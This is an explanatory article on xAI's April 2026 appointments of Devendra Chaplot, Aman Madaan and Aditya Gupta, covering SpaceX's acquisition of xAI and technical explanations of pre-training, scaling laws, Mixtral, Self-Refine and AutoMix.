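# xAI's April 2026 appointments of Devendra Chaplot, Aman Madaan and Aditya Gupta

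## What changed at xAI in April 2026?

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, put three engineers in charge of the main stages of building its models. Devendra Chaplot took over pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns by predicting huge amounts of data. Aman Madaan took over model factory and tooling, which covers the infrastructure, data pipelines and workflows used to build and improve models. Aditya Gupta took over post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into a usable assistant or agent. His post also covered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers or actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well.

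Business Insider made the changes public when it reported on an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, an executive at SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX had bought xAI two months earlier. According to Telecomlive's *Indian-origin engineers gain leadership roles as Musk’s xAI undergoes major overhaul*, one of several stories that relayed the report, Nicolls wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its peers and was acting to catch up as quickly as possible.

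### xAI, Grok and the purchase by SpaceX

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with engineers from rivals including Microsoft and Google, as an alternative to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Elon's Inner Circle* (Beltran, 2025) traces the venture to Musk's falling-out with OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He publicly disowned it in February 2023 after it took a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. xAI's main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. By early 2026 xAI also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter.

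On February 2, 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI. According to Berg (2026) in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, the aim was to launch data centers into space, and SpaceX was already planning to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* mentions a planned constellation of one million satellites that would work as a data center network. In its announcement, SpaceX said the mission was to "make a sentient sun", which *xAI Blasts Off* interprets as a fanciful description of highly advanced AI.

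Money was a more immediate concern, and the deal gave xAI's research access to more financing, according to the same article. SpaceX paid entirely in its own stock, on undisclosed terms, and the combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion, more than any other private company in the world. SpaceX hoped to raise roughly $50 billion from the share sale, possibly as early as June. xAI's former owners now held SpaceX shares, and new SpaceX investors would also be buying into an AI developer.

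That sale was close when Nicolls wrote the memo. In an article on finance chief Anthony Armstrong's departure from xAI about two months after the purchase, CFO Dive cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had submitted a draft registration to the US securities regulator the previous week. By late June, SpaceX had gone public with a $2 trillion valuation (Gibson, 2026, *SpaceX speeds AI push with strategic hires*).

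xAI itself was in a less settled state. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported in mid-March that Musk was rebuilding the company from the ground up. It had by then recruited Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools. The April appointments belong to that rebuilding, though Chaplot reportedly stayed in the new post for only about a month.

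### What the three teams do to a model

A language model is a program that, given some text, estimates how likely each possible continuation is. It processes and predicts text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Training a model means changing its parameters, the numbers that determine those estimates. A large model has billions of parameters, too many to set by hand.

Suppose many web pages contain the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The table follows that sentence through the three teams, assuming they divide the work as their job names suggest.

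| Team | What happens to the sentence | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan: model factory and tooling | Data pipelines collect the pages, remove duplicates and cut the text into tokens | Training data, and the tools to run and test a model |
| Chaplot: pre-training | The model predicts each next token, and training changes its parameters to make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" | A model that continues text well |
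| Gupta: post-training and reinforcement learning | The model sees examples of good replies, then tries replies of its own, and training favors those that score well | An assistant that answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France |

A pre-trained model continues text. On the web, a question about the capital of France often appears in a quiz, so the model may follow it with a question about the capital of Spain, even though it has learned the answer. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions.

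Madaan's team comes first in the table, but its work continues into the later stages. Post-training needs its own data and tests, and engineers may have to return to the pipelines or the pre-training data to fix a weakness in the finished assistant. *3 Indian-Origin Engineers Get Top Leadership Roles At Elon Musk’s xAI* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls this part of the job "the plumbing", which is a fair but incomplete description. Chaplot's and Gupta's teams would both depend on this work. A fault in a shared pipeline can waste a long training run, and a slow test can delay every decision that depends on its result.

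### One company, three names

The company was still called xAI when the three engineers took up their posts. On May 6, Musk announced that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and become part of SpaceX, with its AI products under the name SpaceXAI. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) notes that the announcement coincided with an agreement to give Anthropic, a rival AI developer, access to xAI's Colossus 1 supercomputer.

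The new name may be slightly older than that. Glitchwire's *xAI is dead long live SpaceXAI* places it in an April deal with Cursor, which would mean that SpaceX was already using it around the time of the memo. This is a single claim from a minor outlet, and it doesn't affect the account of the appointments. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported that the company's account on X formally announced the rebranding on July 6, five months after the merger. For two months, then, a writer could reasonably have used either name.

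On October 4, Musk posted that he would rename the AI unit SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) both connect the decision to President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The post only announced an intention, but the name seems to be in use, since The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, a report on layoffs in the unit, calls it the "SpaceX Super Intelligence group". A careers page headed SpaceXSI therefore belongs to the company that was xAI in April, not to a new Musk venture.

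### How good is the evidence?

Nearly everything public about the April memo comes from Business Insider's report. Telecomlive's two stories on the memo both credit Business Insider, so they don't independently confirm it. The first misspells the memo author's name as "Nicholls", while the second, *Elon Musk elevates Indian-origin trio to leadership roles in xAI overhaul*, has the correct "Nicolls". Kanchwala's article adds details of the engineers' education and earlier jobs but gives no source for the appointments, so it may not be independent either.

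These stories are written for Indian readers, and they pick out Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta because all three are of Indian origin. Their jobs cover the central work of training a model, so treating them together makes technical sense. But the journalists chose the grouping, and it isn't evidence that Nicolls had set up a ruling trio.

Kanchwala's article opens by saying that xAI is preparing to merge with SpaceX, but its closing paragraph correctly places the restructuring after SpaceX acquired xAI. Berg reported the acquisition on the day Musk announced it, more than two months before Kanchwala wrote, and CFO Dive gives the same date, citing a press release. The confusion most likely arose because xAI kept operating under its own name after SpaceX bought it. Telecomlive's description of xAI as "merging more closely" with SpaceX fits that stage better.

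There is firmer support for the position of Nicolls, who is said to have ordered the April changes. An organization chart by Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, last updated on May 7, describes him as a SpaceX senior vice president "now in charge of xAI". It also refers to a reorganization of xAI's senior leadership after the merger and records that every co-founder except Musk had left.

The memo is stronger evidence of the appointments than of xAI's condition. An executive in charge of a company knows who has been given which job, and is unlikely to get this wrong in a message telling staff whom to report to. "Clearly behind" is a judgment, and the two quoted words don't show how far behind xAI was or on what measure. SpaceX had little to gain from press coverage of such a remark just before selling shares, which makes it more believable as a candid view. But a manager brought in to fix a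 company has good reason to describe its condition as poor, since a low starting point makes later progress look better and sweeping changes easier to justify to staff.

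## Who is Devendra Chaplot, and what does a head of pre-training do?

Devendra Singh Chaplot had been publicly associated with xAI for less than four weeks when Business Insider reported on the April memo. He began his career in robotics and turned to language models in 2023, when he joined the French startup Mistral AI in its first year. His work there is the part of his record closest to the job Nicolls gave him.

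### From IIT Bombay to xAI

Chaplot graduated in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 2014. He also spent almost a year at Samsung Electronics in South Korea, according to NDTV's *Devendra Singh Chaplot*. His PhD in machine learning, at Carnegie Mellon University, was about robots that find their own way around buildings. One of his advisers was Abhinav Gupta, who is not the Aditya Gupta of the April memo. AI Engineer's *Devendra Chaplot*, a conference biography, dates the doctorate to 2021 and says he then held a research post at Facebook AI Research before joining Mistral in 2023 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. NDTV says he joined Mistral in 2020, which can't be right because the company was founded in 2023.

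On his personal website, Chaplot lists Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large as models he helped train. He also led the team that trained Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, which accept images as well as text. At Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, he worked on Tinker, which AI Engineer describes as a service that lets researchers fine-tune a model without managing the many machines involved.

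Chaplot announced his move to SpaceX and xAI on X in mid-March 2026. New India Abroad's embedded copy of the post is dated March 13, while other outlets give March 14, probably because of time zones. He wrote that he would be "working closely with Elon and team to build superintelligence", and Musk welcomed him in a reply. NDTV reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of technical staff, so the memo gave him a management role he had not publicly held when he joined.

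News stories have tended to overstate Chaplot's earlier roles. FinTech Weekly's *xAI's Superintelligence Push Just Got a Co-Founder of Mistral AI* makes the claim in its headline, and a summary box in NDTV's article calls him a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab (TML) as well. In his announcement, which Open Magazine's *Elon Musk welcomes IIT Bombay graduate Devendra Singh Chaplot to xAI team* quotes at length, Chaplot wrote of building models "on the founding teams of Mistral and TML". An older biography by Chaplot uses the title "Research Scientist at Mistral AI". A startup's founding team usually includes its first employees, and Mistral's founders were Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, so "early Mistral researcher" is the accurate label. He was no less qualified for the xAI post, which called for someone who had trained models.

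### A robot that maps as it explores

A robot in an unfamiliar building needs to know its position to draw a map, but it also needs a map to work out its position. Engineers call solving both problems together simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. In *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM*, Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020) tackled this task for a robot with an ordinary color camera and imperfect motion sensors. The robot had to see as much of a building as possible in a limited time.

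Many researchers at the time trained a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. Such a network has to discover mapping, memory and route planning all at once, from a reward for exploring. Chaplot's system splits the work into a loop:

1. A neural network converts each camera image into a small overhead map of obstacles and explored space. It also corrects the robot's estimated position by comparing successive maps, then adds the new piece to the overall map.
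2. A second network looks at the overall map and picks a distant goal, such as the far end of an unexplored corridor. It picks a new one every 25 steps. Reinforcement learning trains this network, with newly explored area as the reward.
3. A conventional path-finding algorithm, with nothing learned in it, computes the shortest route to that goal and marks a point a short way along it.
4. A third network looks at the camera image and chooses the next movement towards that point: forward, left or right.

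The planner in the third step needs no training, because algorithms for finding shortest paths already exist. The system uses learning for tasks that hand-written rules handle badly, such as recognizing a wall in a photograph, and for guessing which unexplored areas are worth visiting.

The researchers tested the system in simulations built from scans of real buildings. On one set, it covered 94.8% of the explorable area within 1,000 steps, compared with 78.9% for the best single-network system. On a second set, of larger buildings it had never trained on, it covered about 73 square meters, compared with 55. An adapted version won a 2019 competition in which robots had to reach given coordinates. The team also ran the system on a physical robot.

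xAI appointed Chaplot in April to lead pre-training. His work at Mistral shows the skills a pre-training team needs much more clearly than his navigation research, which used networks that were tiny by the standards of language models. FinTech Weekly argued that his navigation background suited a company combining rockets and AI, and it may have.

### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

*Mistral 7B*, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues published in October 2023, presented a language model of about 7 billion parameters that was unusually strong for its size. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and consists of many stacked layers. Each layer has two main parts, an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part that then processes each token separately.

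Attention needs more memory as a text gets longer, because the model has to store data about every earlier token. To reduce this, Mistral 7B has the 32 attention units in each layer share 8 sets of stored data, which cuts the storage to a quarter. It also limits each layer to a window of at most 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because a token near the edge of the window already carries information from its own window in the layer below. Over 32 layers, the theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens.

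The model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, nearly twice its size, on every benchmark in the paper. It scored 60.1% to Llama's 55.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 30.5% to 18.9% on a set of short programming problems. Mistral let anyone download and use it. The paper gives almost no information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the design and how much from better training text.

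*Mixtral of Experts* followed in January 2024. Mixtral keeps most of Mistral 7B's design but uses a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. In every layer it replaces the one feed-forward block with eight, the "experts". A small router scores the eight for each token, sends the token to the top two and adds their outputs together, weighted by the scores:

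output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x)

Here x is the token's current representation, E₁ and E₂ are the two chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that sum to 1. The chosen pair may change from one token to the next, and from one layer to the next for the same token.

Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies. Readers can reproduce the count from the published dimensions. Each of the 32 layers has eight experts, and each expert has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336, or about 176 million, parameters.

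| Part of Mixtral | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45.1 billion (8 per layer) | 11.3 billion (2 per layer) |
| Attention, token tables and the rest | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

Mixtral therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model while drawing on the capacity of a much larger one. All 47 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. In the paper's tests, it scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (70.6% against 69.9%) and much higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (28.4% against 13.8%), with less than a fifth of the active parameters. The researchers also looked for experts that specialized in topics such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. The router seemed to choose experts more by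 syntax, for instance sending indentation in code to the same ones.

Leading models passed these scores long ago, and both of Mistral's models are small by 2026 standards. Their lasting contribution was to show that a small team at a company less than a year old could compete with much bigger ones by getting more out of each unit of computation. According to AI Engineer, Chaplot similarly cares more about performance per unit of active compute than about raw parameter counts.

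The papers don't show how much of this work Chaplot did. He is the first author of the navigation paper, and in machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. *Mistral 7B* has 18 authors and *Mixtral of Experts* has 26, both listed alphabetically by first name, so his position, fifth on one and seventh on the other, doesn't show how much he contributed. Neither paper specifies who chose the data, wrote the training code or monitored the run. As an author, he probably saw firsthand how a small team trains a competitive model, but this doesn't establish that he ran pre-training at Mistral. On his own website, he claims to have led only the multimodal team.

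### How a team pre-trains a model

#### Choosing the data

A pre-training team starts by choosing the text to train the model on. After data pipelines remove duplicates, spam and machine-generated filler, the team sets the mixture, meaning the share of training that each kind of text gets.

Suppose a team has 10 trillion tokens of good web text and 1 trillion tokens of code, and plans to train on 20 trillion tokens. If it samples in proportion to size, code makes up about 9% of training. If it raises that share to 25% to make the model better at programming, the run needs 5 trillion tokens of code, which means five passes over the whole code collection. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as good as fresh text, and that further repetition adds less and less. Since five passes is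 just beyond that point, the team might settle for a 20% share, which takes four passes, or look for more code.

#### The next-token loss

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a text of T tokens, that number is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The term p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after "I really like", this token contributes −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

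The loss is the average of these contributions. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the loss is about 1.46 and the perplexity about 4.3, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options.

After each batch of text, the training software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pre-training can use trillions of tokens because the right answers are already in the text, so no person has to label anything.

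#### Architecture and small test runs

The team also has to decide how many layers and experts the model has, how wide the layers are, how many experts are active at once, and how far back attention reaches. Engineers test these options on small models because testing them at full size isn't feasible.

To find out whether more code helps, for example, they might train two models of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, identical except for the mixture. They would then compare the models' losses on text that neither was trained on. Each test takes around 1/500,000 of the computation of the large run worked out below, so a team can run hundreds of them. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or even harm it, so careful teams repeat a promising test at several sizes to see whether the advantage holds as the models grow.

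#### Scaling laws

Extrapolating from small runs is possible because the loss falls in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows smooth curves as the model, the data or the computation grows, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

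L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. A team with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data, and the formula shows how much a bad balance hurts the model's performance. DeepMind compared its earlier model, Gopher, with a new one, Chinchilla.

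| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approximate compute | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained with a similar amount of computation, but it beat Gopher on most tests. The lesson at the time was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later found errors in the fitted constants, though its corrected version still supports the 20-to-1 ratio. Developers now often train well past that ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for millions of users.

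The constants apply only to one model design and one dataset, so a new team has to measure its own. A better data mixture or architecture lowers the whole curve, and much of a pre-training research group's work between large runs is finding such improvements.

#### The main run

Then the team commits. A simple formula estimates the size of the commitment:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters, because the model doesn't use the others for that token.

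Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 100 times the compute of Chinchilla. The numbers are illustrative, and xAI has not confirmed them for any Grok model. If the model had Mixtral's ratio of total to active parameters, it would have about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, and using that figure in the formula by mistake would overestimate the compute more than threefold. The estimate leaves out test runs, failed attempts and some of the compute used for attention on long texts. The run's length depends on the number of chips and on how much of their theoretical speed it achieves, which is largely an infrastructure problem.

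#### What goes wrong

Sometimes the loss jumps in the middle of a run. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 such spikes during the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter model of the same name. After each spike, the engineers restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. When they later trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, no spike appeared. The spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the parameters, which is hard to foresee.

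Mixtures of experts can waste parameters if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts early in training. Those experts learn faster, so the router sends them even more tokens and the other experts go largely unused. Designers usually add a correction that spreads tokens more evenly.

Other failures don't show up in the loss curve. The training data may include test questions, which makes the model seem better than it is. Or the data may lack something important, and nobody notices until the post-training team tries to build on the model, when most of the money has been spent. A new head of pre-training may also inherit a run whose data and design someone else chose. Even a good appointment can therefore take months to affect a finished model, and Chaplot reportedly had about one month.

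### What xAI asked of the team

xAI doesn't seem to have published a description of Chaplot's job, but it did advertise for engineers to work in the same area. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for pre-training, undated and now closed, offered $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus equity. The first duty was "training trillion parameter neural networks at scale", along with smaller specialized models. xAI didn't say whether it was counting total or active parameters, which as Mixtral shows can differ by a factor of three or four.

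The other two duties were quickly applying the latest published methods and developing new ideas for pre-training. xAI required expertise in "all kinds of scaling laws", experience of training across many chips, and an interest in designing the model and the hardware together. That interest makes sense for a company with its own giant computing clusters, since a design that is efficient in theory can leave chips idle while they wait for data from one another.

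In the same advertisement, xAI described its structure as flat and said it expected every employee to do hands-on work, so Chaplot's post was probably more technical than the title "head" suggests. Judging from how pre-training works, he would have had to decide which of the team's many small experiments to carry over into the large run, and when the evidence was good enough to start it. Neither the memo's reported contents nor the advertisement states this explicitly.

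### Why the post mattered in 2026

For a couple of years before the memo, pre-training had looked less exciting than reinforcement learning for reasoning, which got most of the attention. Raschka calls pre-training "boring" but still important, because it supplies the knowledge that later stages draw on.

OpenAI's own figures support some of this. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. The post, published on November 22, includes the company's pre-training record, which gives the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about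 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By the formula above, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement came late. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, though it was released almost three years later, and that the gains resumed with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate.

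If that is right, Nicolls chose a head of pre-training about two months after progress in pre-training had become fast again, at least at OpenAI. He can't have seen these figures, which came out seven months later, and they don't cover xAI's models. But xAI was "clearly behind" in April, and it risked falling further behind if its rivals' base models had just begun to improve this quickly.

Observers disagree about what the bend in the curve means. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and released a backlog of ordinary research progress all at once. If so, the jump reflects OpenAI's recovery more than a new pace for the whole field. That would be encouraging for a company in xAI's position, since it would mean that a developer can stall for two years and still catch up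 quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The blog describes this as doubtful but notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges the test set is small.

A low loss isn't enough to make a strong product either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He is Anthropic's chief science officer and was first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from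 reinforcement learning, the work Gupta was responsible for at xAI.

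## Who is Aman Madaan, and what is model factory and tooling?

Aman Madaan had worked at xAI for about two years when Nicolls wrote the memo. Unlike Chaplot, he was already running part of the company, having led the work on Grok's main model and its voice features since February 2026. In the memo, Nicolls moved him from those products to the shared systems that engineers use to build models. Madaan's best-known research, from his doctorate, is about improving a model's answers after its training has finished.

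### From Visa to xAI

According to his website, Madaan earned a master's degree in computer science at IIT Bombay, with a thesis on extracting numerical relations from text, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015 to work for Visa. He then worked at Oracle before starting a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Yiming Yang. After that he joined xAI.

Stackforce's *Aman Madaan*, a third-party copy of his career profile, adds dates and details. At Visa, he built models that produced daily shopping recommendations for half a billion cardholders. He joined Oracle in December 2017 to work on an analytics platform and returned to university in August 2019. During his doctorate, he spent two summers at Google, the second working on its chatbot, Bard. He started at xAI in March 2024, eight months after Musk launched it.

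Madaan's job at Visa gets little attention, but it involved a system that has to process data on half a billion people every day. That work is closer to a model factory than most of his published research is.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, borrowed the way people revise a draft. The method is a loop with one language model in every role:

1. The model writes a first answer to a request.
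2. The same model reads the request and its answer, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt push it to name a particular fault and a way to fix it.
3. The model writes a new answer, with all its earlier answers and feedback in front of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback includes a signal to stop, or until the model reaches a limit of four rounds.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

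fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the answer after t revisions, fbₜ is the feedback on it, and p_fb and p_refine are the two prompts. M is the same model in both lines, and its parameters never change, so the method needs no extra training, only more computation each time the model answers. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as test-time scaling, the general name for using more computation to produce an answer. Madaan describes this as the overarching theme of his research.

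In one example, the model had to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. Its first version added them one by one in a loop. The feedback was that this was slow and that the loop could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2, which the second version used. For N = 1 million, this replaces a million additions with a few operations.

The researchers tried the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The baseline was the same model answering once. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three:

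| Task | What the score measures | One answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with fitting names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
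| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | Share of concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving math problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The paper reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points. A simple average of all 21 results is 18.7 points, with averages for each model ranging from 13.5 for GPT-3.5 to 25.0 for GPT-4. These averages combine different kinds of scores, some based on the preferences of human judges or GPT-4 itself, so a 20-point gain doesn't mean the models got 20% more answers right. On math, the only task in which each problem has a single right answer, no model gained more than 0.2 points.

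Self-Refine produces several answers, so its advantage might come just from having more tries. To test this, the team had ChatGPT write four separate first answers and asked people to compare them with the refined one. People still preferred the refined answer to all four.

On math, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from math and code in which revision hadn't helped, and found that the feedback was usually at fault. It proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of the cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

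### What later work found about self-correction

Seven months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois published what was in effect a reply, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested models that had to review their own reasoning without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so prompting the model to find problems can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

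Some researchers had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues criticized Self-Refine for a different reason. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, Madaan's team hadn't clearly told the model to use every concept in its first answer, but their feedback step checked for missing ones. They reported that self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, a later version of the model scored 81.8 on its first try. Running the Self-Refine loop on that answer lowered the score to 75.1.

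This undermines one of the paper's biggest gains, but not its results on dialogue or code. Huang and colleagues studied reasoning, and they accept that a model may be able to judge whether a reply is inappropriate even when it can't find a mistake in its own logic.

Researchers then tried to train self-correction directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents SCoRe, a method that made a model's second attempts at competition math problems 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a Chinese reasoning model, reports that self-verification and reflection appeared to emerge during reinforcement learning, without human examples of either.

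Reasoning models now do some of this checking before they answer, which leaves less for a separate loop to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction to such models improves them little and makes them much slower. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It hypothesizes that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to repair.

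How much self-correction helps depends as much on the task as on the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to set variables to true or false so that a formula held. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average. Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%. On an expert-level exam, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, Gemini Pro went only from 34.2% to 35.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

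The strongest model gained the most in the 2023 Self-Refine experiments, but by 2026 the strongest models often gained the least. Vicuna-13B, a small model in those experiments, couldn't reliably write feedback in the required format or act on it, so a model needed a certain level of ability to benefit. Stav and colleagues suggest that the best recent models gain little from a second look because their first answers are good or because they already correct themselves while reasoning.

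### AutoMix

In October 2023, the same month as the critique from Google DeepMind, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues published *AutoMix*, which used self-checking for the more modest purpose of deciding when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one. Madaan had begun the work during an internship at Google. Swaroop Mishra co-authored both papers. The papers' findings can be reconciled, because a model may be bad at correcting an answer but still have some ability to detect that it is doubtful.

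AutoMix handles questions about a given text. The small model answers, then checks its answer against the text several times. AutoMix uses the share of checks that mark the answer correct as the model's confidence. In one example, the text dates the first tea drinking to about 2737 BC, but Llama 2 13B answered 1990. The same model then checked this answer against the text and marked it incorrect.

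A separate program, the router, then decides whether to keep the answer or send the question to the larger model. The simplest version uses a fixed confidence threshold. A more elaborate one treats the confidence score as unreliable evidence of the question's difficulty, and learns how far to trust it from as few as 50 examples. It can also keep a doubtful answer if the larger model would probably fail too, to avoid paying for a second wrong answer.

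The savings come from the gap in price. The researchers counted a call to GPT-3.5 as 1 unit and a call to GPT-4 as 60. Each question costs 1 unit to answer and 1 to check, plus 60 if it goes to GPT-4. If the router passes on 40% of questions, the average cost is

1 + 1 + 0.4 × 60 = 26 units

compared with 60 for always using GPT-4, a saving of 57%. The 40% is only an illustration, but the paper reports savings of over 50% for comparable performance. Because the method needs a text to check the answer against, it doesn't suit ordinary factual questions.

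The paper's author list includes an Aditya Gupta. That alone doesn't establish that he is the engineer whom Nicolls put in charge of post-training.

### Was the April job a promotion?

In Telecomlive's second headline, Musk elevated the three engineers, and in Kanchwala's they got "top leadership roles". These descriptions fit Chaplot, who had joined as a member of technical staff. They fit Madaan less well, because he already had a leadership role and lost his products under the memo.

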